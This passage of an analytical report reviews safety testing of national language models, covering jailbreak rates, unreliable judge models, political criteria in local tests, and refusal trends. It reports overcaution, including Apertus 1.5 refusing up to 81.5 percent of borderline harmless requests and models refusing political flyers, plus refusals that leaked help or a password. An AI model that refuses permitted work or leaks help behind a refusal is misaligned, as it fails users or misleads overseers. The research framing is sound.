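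Apertus 8B did about as well as Meta's model of the same size. But EuroLLM and ALLaM, two small models from publicly backed projects, resisted jailbreaks far better than either Apertus model. Apertus's weaker result therefore seems to reflect the Swiss team's choice more than a limit on what such projects can achieve. However, HarmBench does not measure how many harmless requests EuroLLM and ALLaM refuse, and a weak model can score well because it fails to process the prompts correctly. Teuken gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests, perhaps because it could not follow the longer prompts.

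The team also used LinguaSafe, a test in 12 languages that weights unsafe answers by severity. On requests about crime, Apertus 70B scored 39.1 in English and between 38.1 and 44.0 in the other languages (lower is better). These scores are fairly even, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues list LinguaSafe among the safety tests in which they found problems.

### More refusals in version 1.5

The project released version 1.5 in October 2026. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million text examples used in fine-tuning, or 0.4 percent, teach refusals. Most of these seem to come from a public safety collection by NVIDIA. Some answers in that collection refused harmless requests and others complied with dangerous ones, so the team had one of OpenAI's open models write new answers and one of Alibaba's check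 them. Some of the Swiss model's refusals therefore probably come from OpenAI's safety training.

The team left most of the safety training to later stages. In preference training, the model wrote several answers to each of about 243,000 prompts, some of them about safety. A judge model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, scored the answers for helpfulness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. Before this stage, the 70B model went through a similar one with answers that other models had written.

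A final stage trained the 8B model on the Apertus charter, a published statement of the principles that should guide the model. The model answers a request x, and the judge model reads this answer alongside the charter and writes feedback f on how to improve it. Training then compares two predictions for each token t of the original answer y, one that the model makes from the request alone and one that it makes with the feedback added. It reduces the difference between them:

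loss = Σ KL[ P(· | x, y_<t) ‖ P(· | x, f, y_<t) ]

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The model gradually learns to respond to the bare request as it would if it had already seen the feedback.

This stage took two hours on 128 processors. Its 8,354 prompts came from an English safety collection, so any benefit in Italian or Romansh depends on refusals carrying over from English. The team left the stage out of the released 70B model because it seemed to damage the model's maths performance. After the release, they traced the damage to a mismatch in tokenizer settings between two training stages.

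The new 8B model gave unsafe answers to 1.3 percent of HarmBench's plain requests, down from 16.2 percent in version 1. The rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks fell much less, from 39.0 to 31.5 percent. The team did not use HarmBench to guide the alignment stages, which makes the improvement on plain requests more convincing.

| Measure, in percent | 8B, version 1 → 1.5 | 70B, version 1 → 1.5 |
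| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe answers, all HarmBench requests | 35.2 → 26.5 | 31.9 → 29.1 |
| Toxic text in a multilingual test | 4.7 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.0 |
| Correct answers to questions on hazardous knowledge | 51.4 → 53.5 | 54.9 → 56.7 |

Most of the progress on plain requests doesn't show in the HarmBench totals, because jailbreaks count about five times as much. The 70B model may have improved less because it skipped the charter stage, although its preference training also differed. Both models produced more toxic text than their predecessors in the multilingual test. Xu and colleagues do not discuss this increase, saying only that toxicity was low throughout.

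They also report that the 8B model gained 11.4 points on ToxiGen, a test of recognising implied hate speech. They measure this gain from a version 1 score of 70.4, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues had reported 80.2 for what appears to be the same model, which would reduce the gain to 1.6 points.

The safety training also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. On a set of borderline requests designed to look harmful, the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6 percent after fine-tuning to 81.5 percent after the later stages, and the 70B model's rose from 2.9 to 67.6 percent. Xu and colleagues caution that some of these requests deserve a refusal. But in Neuwinger and colleagues' test in 60 languages, version 1.5 of the 8B model also refused harmless requests more than twice as often as version 1.

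Most of the increase came during preference training, even though the judge scored only helpfulness. The judge may have rated refusals as the most helpful answers to the safety prompts, and the model may then have learned to refuse prompts it should have answered.

### Filters in a United Nations system

Filters meant to stop jailbreaks are best tested in a finished product. In July 2026, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, audited a system that the United Nations International Computing Centre had built to answer questions about World Bank documents. The system had not yet been released to the public. It searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to Apertus along with the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It is also supposed to refuse harmful questions and questions that the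 documents cannot answer.

Three of the audit's six authors are at EPFL, including Martin Jaggi, a leader of the Apertus project, though Dandapani and colleagues call the audit independent. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in the same set-up for comparison. The UN system presumably used version 1 of Apertus, since the audit came out before version 1.5.

| Test | Apertus system | GPT-5 system |
| --- | --- | --- |
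| Unsafe answers, HarmBench (320 requests), official judge | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench, second judge | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| Unsafe answers, JailbreakBench (100 requests) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT (313 requests) | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Refusals of off-topic trivia (200 questions) | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Refusals of on-topic questions the documents cannot answer (496) | 22.6% | 72.2% |
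| Correct answers drawn from one document (189 questions) | 69.0% | 84.7% |
| Correct answers, mostly combining documents (136 questions) | 58.5% | 85.7% |

The 2.2 percent in the first row is almost certainly too low. HarmBench's official judge model could not process 152 of the 320 Apertus answers because they were too long, and the audit's percentage counts them as safe. A second judge, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 41 of the 320 answers, made up of 31 of the 152 long ones (about 20 percent) and 10 of the other 168 (about 6 percent).

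However, the second judge may have been too strict. It flagged an answer to a request for help buying undisclosed software flaws, although the answer mostly summarised World Bank procurement rules. The true rate is probably between 2.2 and 12.8 percent.

The Apertus team measured a rate of 10.3 percent for plain requests to its 70B model, and 31.9 percent for plain requests and jailbreaks combined. Dandapani and colleagues treat 31.9 percent as the rate for plain requests to the model alone when they describe the 2.2 percent as a tenfold drop. The second judge's 12.8 percent is no better than the 10.3 percent for plain requests, although the two figures come from different judges.

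The audit also did not compare the system with and without its filters, so it cannot show which harmful requests the filters caught. It is unclear what filters the system had, because Dandapani and colleagues mention refusal classifiers already in use but recommend adding one that screens requests before Apertus answers.

The audit's official judge flagged seven of Apertus's answers. In two of them, Apertus clearly complied with the request and invented damaging claims about American politicians. The other five were partial answers or mixed in unrelated World Bank text. Among the long answers, the second judge flagged a one-sided article about the Syrian civil war.

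Almost none of these requests were about World Bank documents, so a filter that rejected off-topic questions would have stopped most of them. The system answered nearly two-thirds of the trivia questions. When asked for the name of a character in a British sitcom, it replied that the documents did not contain the answer and then made one up. Dandapani and colleagues recommend checking the subject of a question before the model answers. This should be much easier than recognising every kind of harm, because the system has such a narrow purpose. But the check should not raise the system's low rate of wrongly refusing legitimate questions, which was 4.5 percent in one test and 1.1 percent in another.

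All of these tests used single questions, mostly in English, so they provide little evidence about long conversations or the other languages UN staff work in.

### Published safety scores for K2 Think and K-EXAONE

In September 2025, MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released the first version of its reasoning model K2 Think, which it reportedly built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Within hours, a security researcher reportedly bypassed K2 Think's safeguards.

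For the second version, the university started from K2-V2 Instruct, an instruct model it had trained itself. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the result the university's first "fully sovereign" reasoning model and lists the share of safe responses in four areas:

- 98.2 percent for violence, hate, crime and medical topics
- 98.0 percent for misinformation and deception
- 97.3 percent for discrimination, bias and toxicity
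- 83.0 percent for privacy, personal information and physical safety, an area MBZUAI itself labels a "critical" risk

The model also refused 89.5 percent of requests for code that exploits software flaws, which MBZUAI describes as an improvement of over 66 percent. Earlier versions refused less than a quarter of such requests if that figure means percentage points, or about half if it means a relative increase.

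MBZUAI controlled every stage of training because it started from its own model, but later stages could still weaken the model's refusals. MBZUAI credits the model's safety to the fine-tuning of K2-V2, which it then trained further on maths, code and science. The four rates describe only the finished model, so they do not show whether this further training weakened its refusals. They also do not show how the model responds in Arabic.

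LG trained K-EXAONE, a model with 236 billion weights, from scratch and taught it safety in a final stage of preference training. The company argues that existing lists of AI risks are mostly Western and miss what is sensitive in Korea. LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) introduces a list of 226 risk areas, 60 of them about Korean history, culture, law or politics. The rest concern universal values, social safety and emerging technology.

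LG's test has ten cases for each area. Four are straightforward requests, two are adversarial, two are conversations with several turns, and two test the model's other languages. Each area has five criteria, and an answer that violates any of them counts as unsafe. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, is the judge. LG also ran WildJailbreak, a public test of harmful and adversarial requests. The table gives the percentage of safe answers when the models reason before answering:

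| Model | LG's test, all areas | LG's test, Korean areas | WildJailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-EXAONE | 96.1 | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG's earlier model) | 58.0 | 60.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 92.5 | 86.3 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 66.2 | 63.5 | 85.5 |

K-EXAONE came first on LG's own test but was 8 points behind OpenAI's model on WildJailbreak. If LG used its list of risks to choose training examples as well as test questions, K-EXAONE had an advantage on LG's test. But it also did far better than EXAONE 4.0 on WildJailbreak, which LG did not write, so at least part of the improvement must be real.

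K-EXAONE can also answer without reasoning first. In that mode, 11.6 percent of its answers on LG's test were unsafe, compared with 3.9 percent with reasoning, although its WildJailbreak result was slightly better. A team that offers both modes therefore needs to test both. Neither test penalizes refusals of harmless requests, so LG's results don't show whether K-EXAONE became as cautious as Apertus 1.5. LG's test has only ten cases per area, too few to show in which of the 226 areas the model is weakest.

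### Does limited capability protect the public?

Apertus 1.5 still gives unsafe answers to nearly a third of HarmBench's jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, not its safety training. They tested the release candidates for dangerous knowledge with refusals disabled.

The argument depends on what a malicious person could do without Apertus. Suppose that such people make N attempts at something harmful, that p is their chance of success with Apertus, and that q is their chance with the best other tool they can get. Releasing Apertus then leads to about this many additional successes:

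N × max(0, p − q)

If a more capable open model is already available and people can remove its refusals too, q is at least as large as p and the result is zero. More refusal training for Apertus would not change that. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models like theirs are still less capable than other open-weight models, which supports the argument.

Their test of hazardous knowledge only partly supports it. Apertus 70B answered 56.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B answered 57.1 percent, so Apertus seems to add little to what people could already get from Llama. Its hazardous knowledge is not unusually limited, though, since Apertus 8B scored 53.5 percent and Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B scored 45.8 percent. Filtering toxic text from the pretraining data evidently did not remove this kind of knowledge. Multiple-choice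 questions also do not measure whether a model could guide someone through a complicated project.

The argument is weakest in the languages a national model is built to serve, where that model may be the best tool available. Human judges rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, on a scale from 0 to 100. Apertus 1.5 8B scored 77.1, EuroLLM 22B scored 3.5 and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B scored 0. Someone who wants to build a weapon can use a stronger model in English, but propaganda aimed at Romansh speakers has to be in good Romansh. Hernández-Cano and colleagues recognised this risk in 2025 and tested by hand whether Apertus could support influence campaigns in languages with little digital text.

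Limited capability protects even less against everyday harms. A chatbot needs no expertise to encourage someone to hurt themselves or to recommend the wrong dose of a medicine, and a weaker model may be more likely to get the dose wrong. On a test of short factual questions, Apertus 1.5 8B gave false answers 71.5 percent of the time and the 70B model 59.6 percent. In the UN system, Apertus assigned real grant figures for Madagascar, Comoros and Mozambique to the wrong countries, and a similar mix-up between medicines could injure a patient.

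For these harms, a national model should be compared with the model that would otherwise have been used, not with q. A teenager who asks a school's chatbot about self-harm is using what the school provides, not looking for the most dangerous model on the internet. If the school would otherwise have offered a safer chatbot, choosing a weaker national model increases the risk, no matter how many stronger models a criminal could download.

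Xu and colleagues apply the argument about capability only to malicious use, and designed their safety training for ordinary users. The 8B model's rate of 1.3 percent on plain requests suggests this training worked for the subjects HarmBench covers, but HarmBench has no category for self-harm or medical advice. The team sensibly tests for harmful health advice by hand before a release. Another project that borrowed the argument without doing this work would leave its users unprotected.

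Apertus also became more capable between versions 1 and 1.5. It learned to interpret images and audio, and gained an optional reasoning mode that raised the 8B model's maths scores by up to 20 points. The 70B model's score on a test of using software tools rose from 58.0 to 70.1 percent. Its hazardous-knowledge score rose by only 1.8 points, but the new abilities could make the same knowledge more useful.

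A project can still argue that its model adds little risk compared with stronger open models if those models improve just as fast. That argument fails for whoever makes the strongest open model, including a national project that catches up. Developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and others can train those weights further. A project that relies on limited capability therefore has to measure that capability before each release, with refusals disabled and in the languages where its model is strongest.

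## What do local-language safety tests miss, and who decides what counts as harm?

Most local-language safety tests are translated from English requests, and a judge model usually scores the answers. Both steps lose information. Native speakers can avoid some of this loss by writing tests about harms in their own country, but they then have to decide what counts as harm. Some test writers have included disagreement with the government.

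### Two models in ten languages

Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran a joint test in the months up to February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full test set has 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, though some languages got only part of it. In total, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and had native speakers check them.

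A judge model rated an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone cause harm. People then checked the ratings and overruled the judge where they disagreed. One model averaged 85.1 percent acceptable answers and the other 73.7 percent, but the institutes do not disclose which model got which score. In every language, both models scored within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results.

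The models were weakest against jailbreaks. Many of these prompts tell the model to keep a password or a customer's bank balance secret and then try to extract it, so they mostly test whether a model sticks to its instructions rather than whether it refuses to help with a crime. The Japanese team found that these attacks worked on one model 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. For the other model, the rates were 33 and 23 percent. The Korean team found 98 attacks that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English.

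The type of attack mattered more than the language. In French, both models resisted over 90 percent of attacks that disguised forbidden words, but only about 20 percent of those that manipulated the output format. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other scored about 14 points lower.

### Refusals that help anyway

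The annotators also recorded which answers were refusals. On the 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, the two models refused 38 and 56 percent of the time in Japanese, but 23 and 44 percent in Mandarin. A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since over 80 percent of the non-refusals in French were acceptable.

Some answers included a refusal or warning but helped anyway. Asked in French how to remove a security tag from a shirt, a model warned that this is illegal without the shop's permission and then listed several methods. Another French answer declined to reveal a password but disclosed it by saying that it was not "Delta012", the actual password. In Farsi, a model refused to provide defence ministry secrets but recommended messaging apps such as Telegram for passing them on. Annotators also saw warnings followed by partial instructions in Cantonese,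 Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though Vij and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

Politeness makes refusals harder to count. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, the models tended to avoid direct refusals, which speakers of these languages might find rude. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, or offered a legal alternative without explicitly refusing. The judge model generally missed a Farsi refusal unless it came at the start of the answer.

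### Harmful answers that the judge missed

The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French and 6.7 percent in Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed on 5 percent or less. Some of these disagreements were only about whether an answer was a refusal. In French, for example, they agreed 97 percent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable.

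The Japanese team published enough detail to separate the two kinds of error. These are the results for the 400 prompts:

| Japanese answers | One model | Other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, also refusals according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

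The judge's acceptability ratings matched people's 90 percent of the time for one model and 95 percent for the other, but the judge identified only 51 and 37 percent of the unacceptable answers, respectively. A team that relied on it would have reported that 10 and 3 percent of answers were unacceptable, instead of 20 and 7.5 percent. The judge never rated an answer unacceptable when people had accepted it. The annotators could see the judge's ratings, and some may have followed them when unsure, so the real disagreement could be larger.

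If p is the true unsafe-answer rate, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 20 percent of the time in both English and Japanese, and the judge catches 90 percent of them in English (an invented figure) but 51 percent in Japanese. With no false alarms, the measured rates are 18 and 10 percent, and the model looks almost twice as safe in Japanese. To correct for this, a team can have native speakers label a few hundred answers, estimate s and f from them, and solve for p:

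p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

It should do this separately for the starting model and the adapted one, because a judge may miss more of one model's unsafe answers than the other's.

The judge also makes different kinds of errors in different languages. In Kiswahili, it counted more refusals than the annotators did and marked some safe answers as unsafe. It rejected a Farsi story about a gunslinger with an Afghan name who defends a town with illegal ammunition, but accepted an English version with a Western name. One example doesn't prove bias, but a team that checked its judge only in English could not have found this discrepancy.

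Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. The Farsi and Telugu labels each came from a single person.

### What translation changes

A small change of wording can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. One English prompt was a request for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "to copy". Differences in law can have the same effect. One Cantonese prompt was a request for help with infringing the copyright of a T. S. Eliot poem, but the annotator judged the answers by Canadian law, under which that copyright had already expired.

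Some Telugu prompts were translated from English versions of Japanese prompts, so any mistake in the English carried over. The Farsi prompts used formal language, although people may well write to a chatbot informally.

The models also often answered in a different language from the prompt. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts in English, and both models often answered them in Mandarin. One of them answered more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu safety score mostly measures English answers. The same prompts therefore test something different in a national model that reliably answers in Telugu.

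### Harms specific to Indonesia

Translating an English safety test cannot add harms that the test left out. Azmi and colleagues added seven types of harm to their Indonesian test: those involving ethnic groups and their customs, religions and beliefs, disputed history, the supernatural, Indonesian people and organisations, support for separatism, and distortion of Pancasila, the state ideology. Each type has its own scoring questions, and an answer can fail for misrepresenting a traditional practice or insulting a religion.

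These questions make a large difference to the results for SahabatAI, the Indonesian model. The table gives its unsafe-answer rate in percent. The rates for general harms are calculated from the overall and local results.

| Language of the prompts | General harms (377 prompts) | Indonesian harms (123 prompts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal Indonesian | 9.8 | 25.2 |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 14.1 | 37.4 |
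| Javanese | 21.0 | 43.9 |
| Sundanese | 28.4 | 54.5 |

A test of only general harms in formal Indonesian would have found that SahabatAI gave unsafe answers just under 10 percent of the time. For Indonesia-specific harms in Sundanese, its rate was more than five times as high. The rates for Indonesia-specific harms have a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference. Some models answered most of the Indonesia-specific prompts safely. Gemma 2, which SahabatAI is apparently based on, gave unsafe answers to only 7.3 percent of them in formal Indonesian, and GPT-4o to 15.4 percent even in Sundanese.

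Not everyone would call all of these failures harmful. Twenty-five of the 123 prompts concern the supernatural, and an answer fails if it makes a supernatural claim without explaining that science has not proven it. Under another scoring question, an answer fails if it belittles a community's traditions, but someone who practises a traditional ritual might find the required disclaimer belittling.

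### Kazakh, Russian and a mixture of both

Many people in Kazakhstan speak both Kazakh and Russian and mix them within a sentence. Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues (2025), in *Qorǵau*, adapted a Chinese safety test to both languages and added questions about Kazakhstan and, in Russian only, about Russia. For 500 direct questions, they also wrote a version that mixes the two languages. GPT-4o judged the answers. The unsafe-answer rates, in percent, show how differently the same models behaved:

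| Model | Kazakh | Russian | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 10.0 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.6 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.8 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| YandexGPT (Yandex, Russia) | 13.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

Llama did worst on prompts that mixed Kazakh and Russian, giving about two and a half times as many unsafe answers as in Russian alone. Separate tests in Kazakh and Russian would have missed this. GPT-4o and Claude did best in Kazakh. Goloburda and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had less information about the subject and gave vaguer answers. YandexGPT sometimes replied "I don't know" in Russian to questions in Kazakh. The researchers suspect that these replies come from a separate filter that works better in Russian.

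On the full test, they also compared two sizes of KazLLM, a Kazakh model, with Meta's instruct versions of Llama 3.1. Judging by its name, the smaller KazLLM comes from Llama 3.1, but the name doesn't show whether its developers started from the pretrained base or the instruct version. The KazLLM with eight billion weights gave unsafe answers to 25.2 percent of the Kazakh questions, compared with 14.1 percent for the Llama model of the same size. It was also less safe in Russian (22.0 against 15.3 percent) and English (5.5 against 1.7 percent). With 70 billion weights, the two models were about equally safe in Kazakh, and KazLLM was slightly safer in Russian and English.

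GPT-4o's verdicts matched human labels on about 90 percent of 1,000 answers in each language, but most of the answers were safe, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between the scoring and human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.595 for Kazakh and 0.522 for Russian, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. These values imply that chance alone would have produced about 76 percent agreement for Kazakh and 81 percent for Russian. Goloburda and colleagues used human labels to decide how strict the scoring should be, which may have made the agreement look better than it would on new answers.

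### Counting disagreement with the government as harm

In the Kazakh–Russian test, the judge checks each response to a question about a local subject against a list of criteria. One is whether a supporter of Kazakhstan's official position would find the response harmful because it contradicts that position. Others are whether the response questions official data, discusses sensitive protests or conflicts, or critically analyzes the official position. Goloburda and colleagues allowed one to three unwanted answers from the judge on lists of four or more questions, so a single yes does not necessarily make a response unsafe. But an accurate account of a protest could still fail on several of these questions, while a refusal always counts as safe.

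These rules largely determine which model ranks as safest in Russian. The next table separates general harms, such as crime, misinformation and hate speech, from questions about Kazakhstan and Russia. It shows the percentage of unsafe answers, calculated from the published counts. A third of the questions in each column are harmless but sound risky, which lowers all the rates.

| Model, tested in Russian | General harms (2,724 questions) | Kazakhstan and Russia (1,659 questions) |
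| --- | --- | --- |
| YandexGPT | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Claude | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 28.0 |
| Vikhr-Nemo 12B (Russian-centred) | 5.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.6 | 32.5 |

Goloburda and colleagues rank YandexGPT as the safest model in Russian, a tenth of a percentage point ahead of Claude. But on general harms, it gave unsafe answers more often than any other of the six models in this comparison, and more than ten times as often as Claude. It ranked first overall because it did so well on the questions about Kazakhstan and Russia. Goloburda and colleagues interpret this as closer alignment with regional norms, but it could equally mean that YandexGPT avoids political subjects, since they also report that it often deflects risky questions by telling people to look on the internet. A Kazakh school that chose a chatbot by the overall score could end up with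 one that avoids politics but is more likely to help with crime.

The Indonesian rule on separatism is narrower. Azmi and colleagues fail an answer if it calls for or supports the separation of any territory from Indonesia, but a neutral history of a separatist movement can pass. The rule is still one-sided, because a model may argue for national unity but not for independence, however peaceful the argument. Critics could reasonably call this political control. Only seven of the 500 parallel prompts concern separatism, so the rule has little effect on any model's overall score. However, a project that trains its model on safe answers to such prompts also teaches the model the rule.

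Other scoring questions in the Indonesian test are less obviously political but could have a similar effect. For hate speech and sensitive information, the judge must consider whether publishing the answer might violate government policies or laws, so an answer rated safe now could be rated unsafe under a new government.

### How models treat criticism of governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) treats such refusals as failures. In March 2026 the board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, asked ten commercial models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or rarely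 enforce them. The models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent about the others.

All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. Yet Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer against the king. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of why it refused, and the Board could not determine whether the pattern of refusals comes from training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because refusals were also unusually common for Taiwan, which has strong free speech protections.

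Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for the permissive and restrictive places. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places but 30 percent of those about restrictive ones. For DeepSeek's R1, the rates were 4 percent and 30 percent. The weights of Llama 4 Maverick and R1 are public, so a national project that starts from either could inherit this pattern without its developers noticing. A standard safety test would not reveal the pattern, and a test that counts every refusal as safe would give the model a higher score for it.

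Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate safety refusals from political ones. They wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half based on posts that Twitter had removed or withheld in five countries and half on subjects that are sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries. They then reduced each prompt to its topic and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about that topic. They count a refusal at this point as censorship, because the harmful request is gone. If R is the refusal rate for the original prompts and C the refusal rate for the bare topics, the drop is

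S = 1 − C/R

Llama 3.3 70B refused 32.5 percent of the original prompts but only 0.9 percent of the topics, so S is 97 percent. A DeepSeek model of the same size refused 25.8 percent of the prompts and 11.8 percent of the topics, so S is 54 percent. DeepSeek made that model by training a Llama model, apparently Llama 3.3, on answers from R1. If so, the further training made Llama refuse somewhat fewer sensitive requests but about 12 times as many bare topics. A single refusal rate would have shown only a modest loss of safety.

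The method probably overcounts censorship. Some of the posts had broken Twitter's rules, so a model might have a good reason to avoid a few of the topics. The study's highest censorship rate, 26.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, is also unreliable because 87 percent of that model's answers to the topic question were irrelevant or nonsensical. Yadav and colleagues found more refusals for Chinese and Russian subjects than for American and French ones, yet concluded that the country made no difference.

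### Local standards or a common minimum?

One argument for local standards is that local people know more about local harms. Indonesians, for example, are more likely than a foreign test writer to recognise an insult to a Javanese minority religion or a dangerous rumour about an ethnic group. Laws also differ between countries, and whoever runs a national chatbot must obey local law. Democracies restrict speech too, and the posts Yadav and colleagues studied came from Germany and France as well as India, Turkey and Russia. A supposedly universal standard written in California would also reflect one society's choices, and a country may have adopted a national model partly to avoid them.

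The argument for a common minimum is that a government should not be able to define criticism of itself as harm. The Oversight Board bases its case on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek, receive and share information. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the treaty as prohibiting laws that penalise criticism of the authorities. The board's approach still allows limits on incitement to violence. Such a minimum would include requests every model should refuse, such as help with a violent crime, and requests no model should refuse merely for being political, such as a peaceful protest flyer.

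Most of the Indonesian categories protect people from insults, discrimination or false information, so they are compatible with such a minimum. The questions about Kazakhstan's official position are incompatible with it because they protect the government from disagreement. The separatism rule could be compatible if it covered only calls for violence.

There is also a practical reason to keep political rules out of a model's weights. A social media company can block a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere, but a refusal trained into a model reaches everyone who downloads it, including citizens living abroad and other projects that adapt the model. If national law requires a restriction, the operator of the national service can apply it with a filter and cite the law to users.

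Test writers can make their results more useful without settling the whole dispute. They can publish the scoring questions and report political subjects separately from crime, self-harm and hate speech. They can also ask a model for the same flyer about their own government and several foreign ones. If the model criticises every government but its own, the developers should have to explain why.

### Ukrainian models and Russian disinformation

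Even if a country has good reason to set its own standard, adapting a model to its language may not make the model follow that standard. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) audited four open models that share a base model but were fine-tuned for different language communities: Google's Gemma, the Ukrainian models Lapa and MamayLM, and the Russian model Saiga. They questioned the models in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten contested wartime narratives, including Russia's claim to Crimea, the idea that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people", and denial of the atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol.

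The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. These results are the reverse of what one might expect from the models' orientations.

Four models and ten narratives are too few to show that Russian fine-tuning generally helps against Russian disinformation. The audit also does not show which part of the training caused the difference. Perhaps the Ukrainian fine-tuning taught the model what to say in Ukrainian about the war but had little effect on its answers in Russian. This would fit Hawkins and colleagues' finding that the same training could change a model's refusals differently in English and in the training language.

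The result does show that adapting a model for Ukrainians doesn't ensure that it will reliably resist propaganda aimed at them. Many Ukrainians read Russian, and a test in Ukrainian alone could miss the weakness. A Ukrainian ministry would need to test its chatbot on these narratives in both languages, with native speakers checking the judge's verdicts in each.

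## How much safety work can a small team do, and who else can test its model?

A small team can test one release of its model carefully. Two native speakers would each need about a working week to read 2,500 answers at a minute per answer. Writing the test requests takes longer, and each new release brings new answers to read. Outsiders can do some of the testing, since anyone can download and question a model with public weights, but they usually start after the release and test what interests them.

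A minimal safety programme would include these tasks:

- Native speakers write requests about local harms, and harmless requests that resemble them, in every language the model serves.
- People judge the answers, or check a sample of a judge model's verdicts.
- The team collects refusals and other safe answers to train on.
- Someone tries to get past the refusals with jailbreaks, mixed languages and long conversations.
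- The team repeats the tests on the exact checkpoint it is about to release.
- After launch, someone reads users' reports of harmful answers, reproduces them and adds them to the test.

The team also has to keep its test requests out of the training data, because a model can memorise answers. When Azmi and colleagues fine-tuned Sailor2, they trained it on 2,014 of their Indonesian requests and kept only the other 500, in their various language versions, for testing. A team that wants to both train and test a model therefore needs several times as many requests as it will test with.

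### What developers publish about their safety work

Lelapa AI, a South African company, built InkubaLM, a model with only 0.4 billion weights, from 2.4 billion tokens of text in five languages. It trained the model on eight processors that Microsoft provided through free cloud credits, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. Lelapa tested InkubaLM on six tasks, which Adan and colleagues class as tests of capability. They mention no safety test. Other projects have published similarly little:

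| Model | Resources or training disclosed | Safety work documented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InkubaLM (South Africa) | 8 processors, on free credits | None mentioned; six capability tests |
| AI Sweden's Llama 3 | 92 processors for 30 days | None mentioned; guardrails left to users of the model |
| LatamGPT | 297 billion tokens of continued pretraining | No safety-training stage; safety tests left to whoever builds a product |
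| N-ATLaS (Nigeria) | 392 million tokens of instruction data | Training on human feedback listed as future work |
| Typhoon 1.5X (Thailand) | Merge of two existing models | No safety results |

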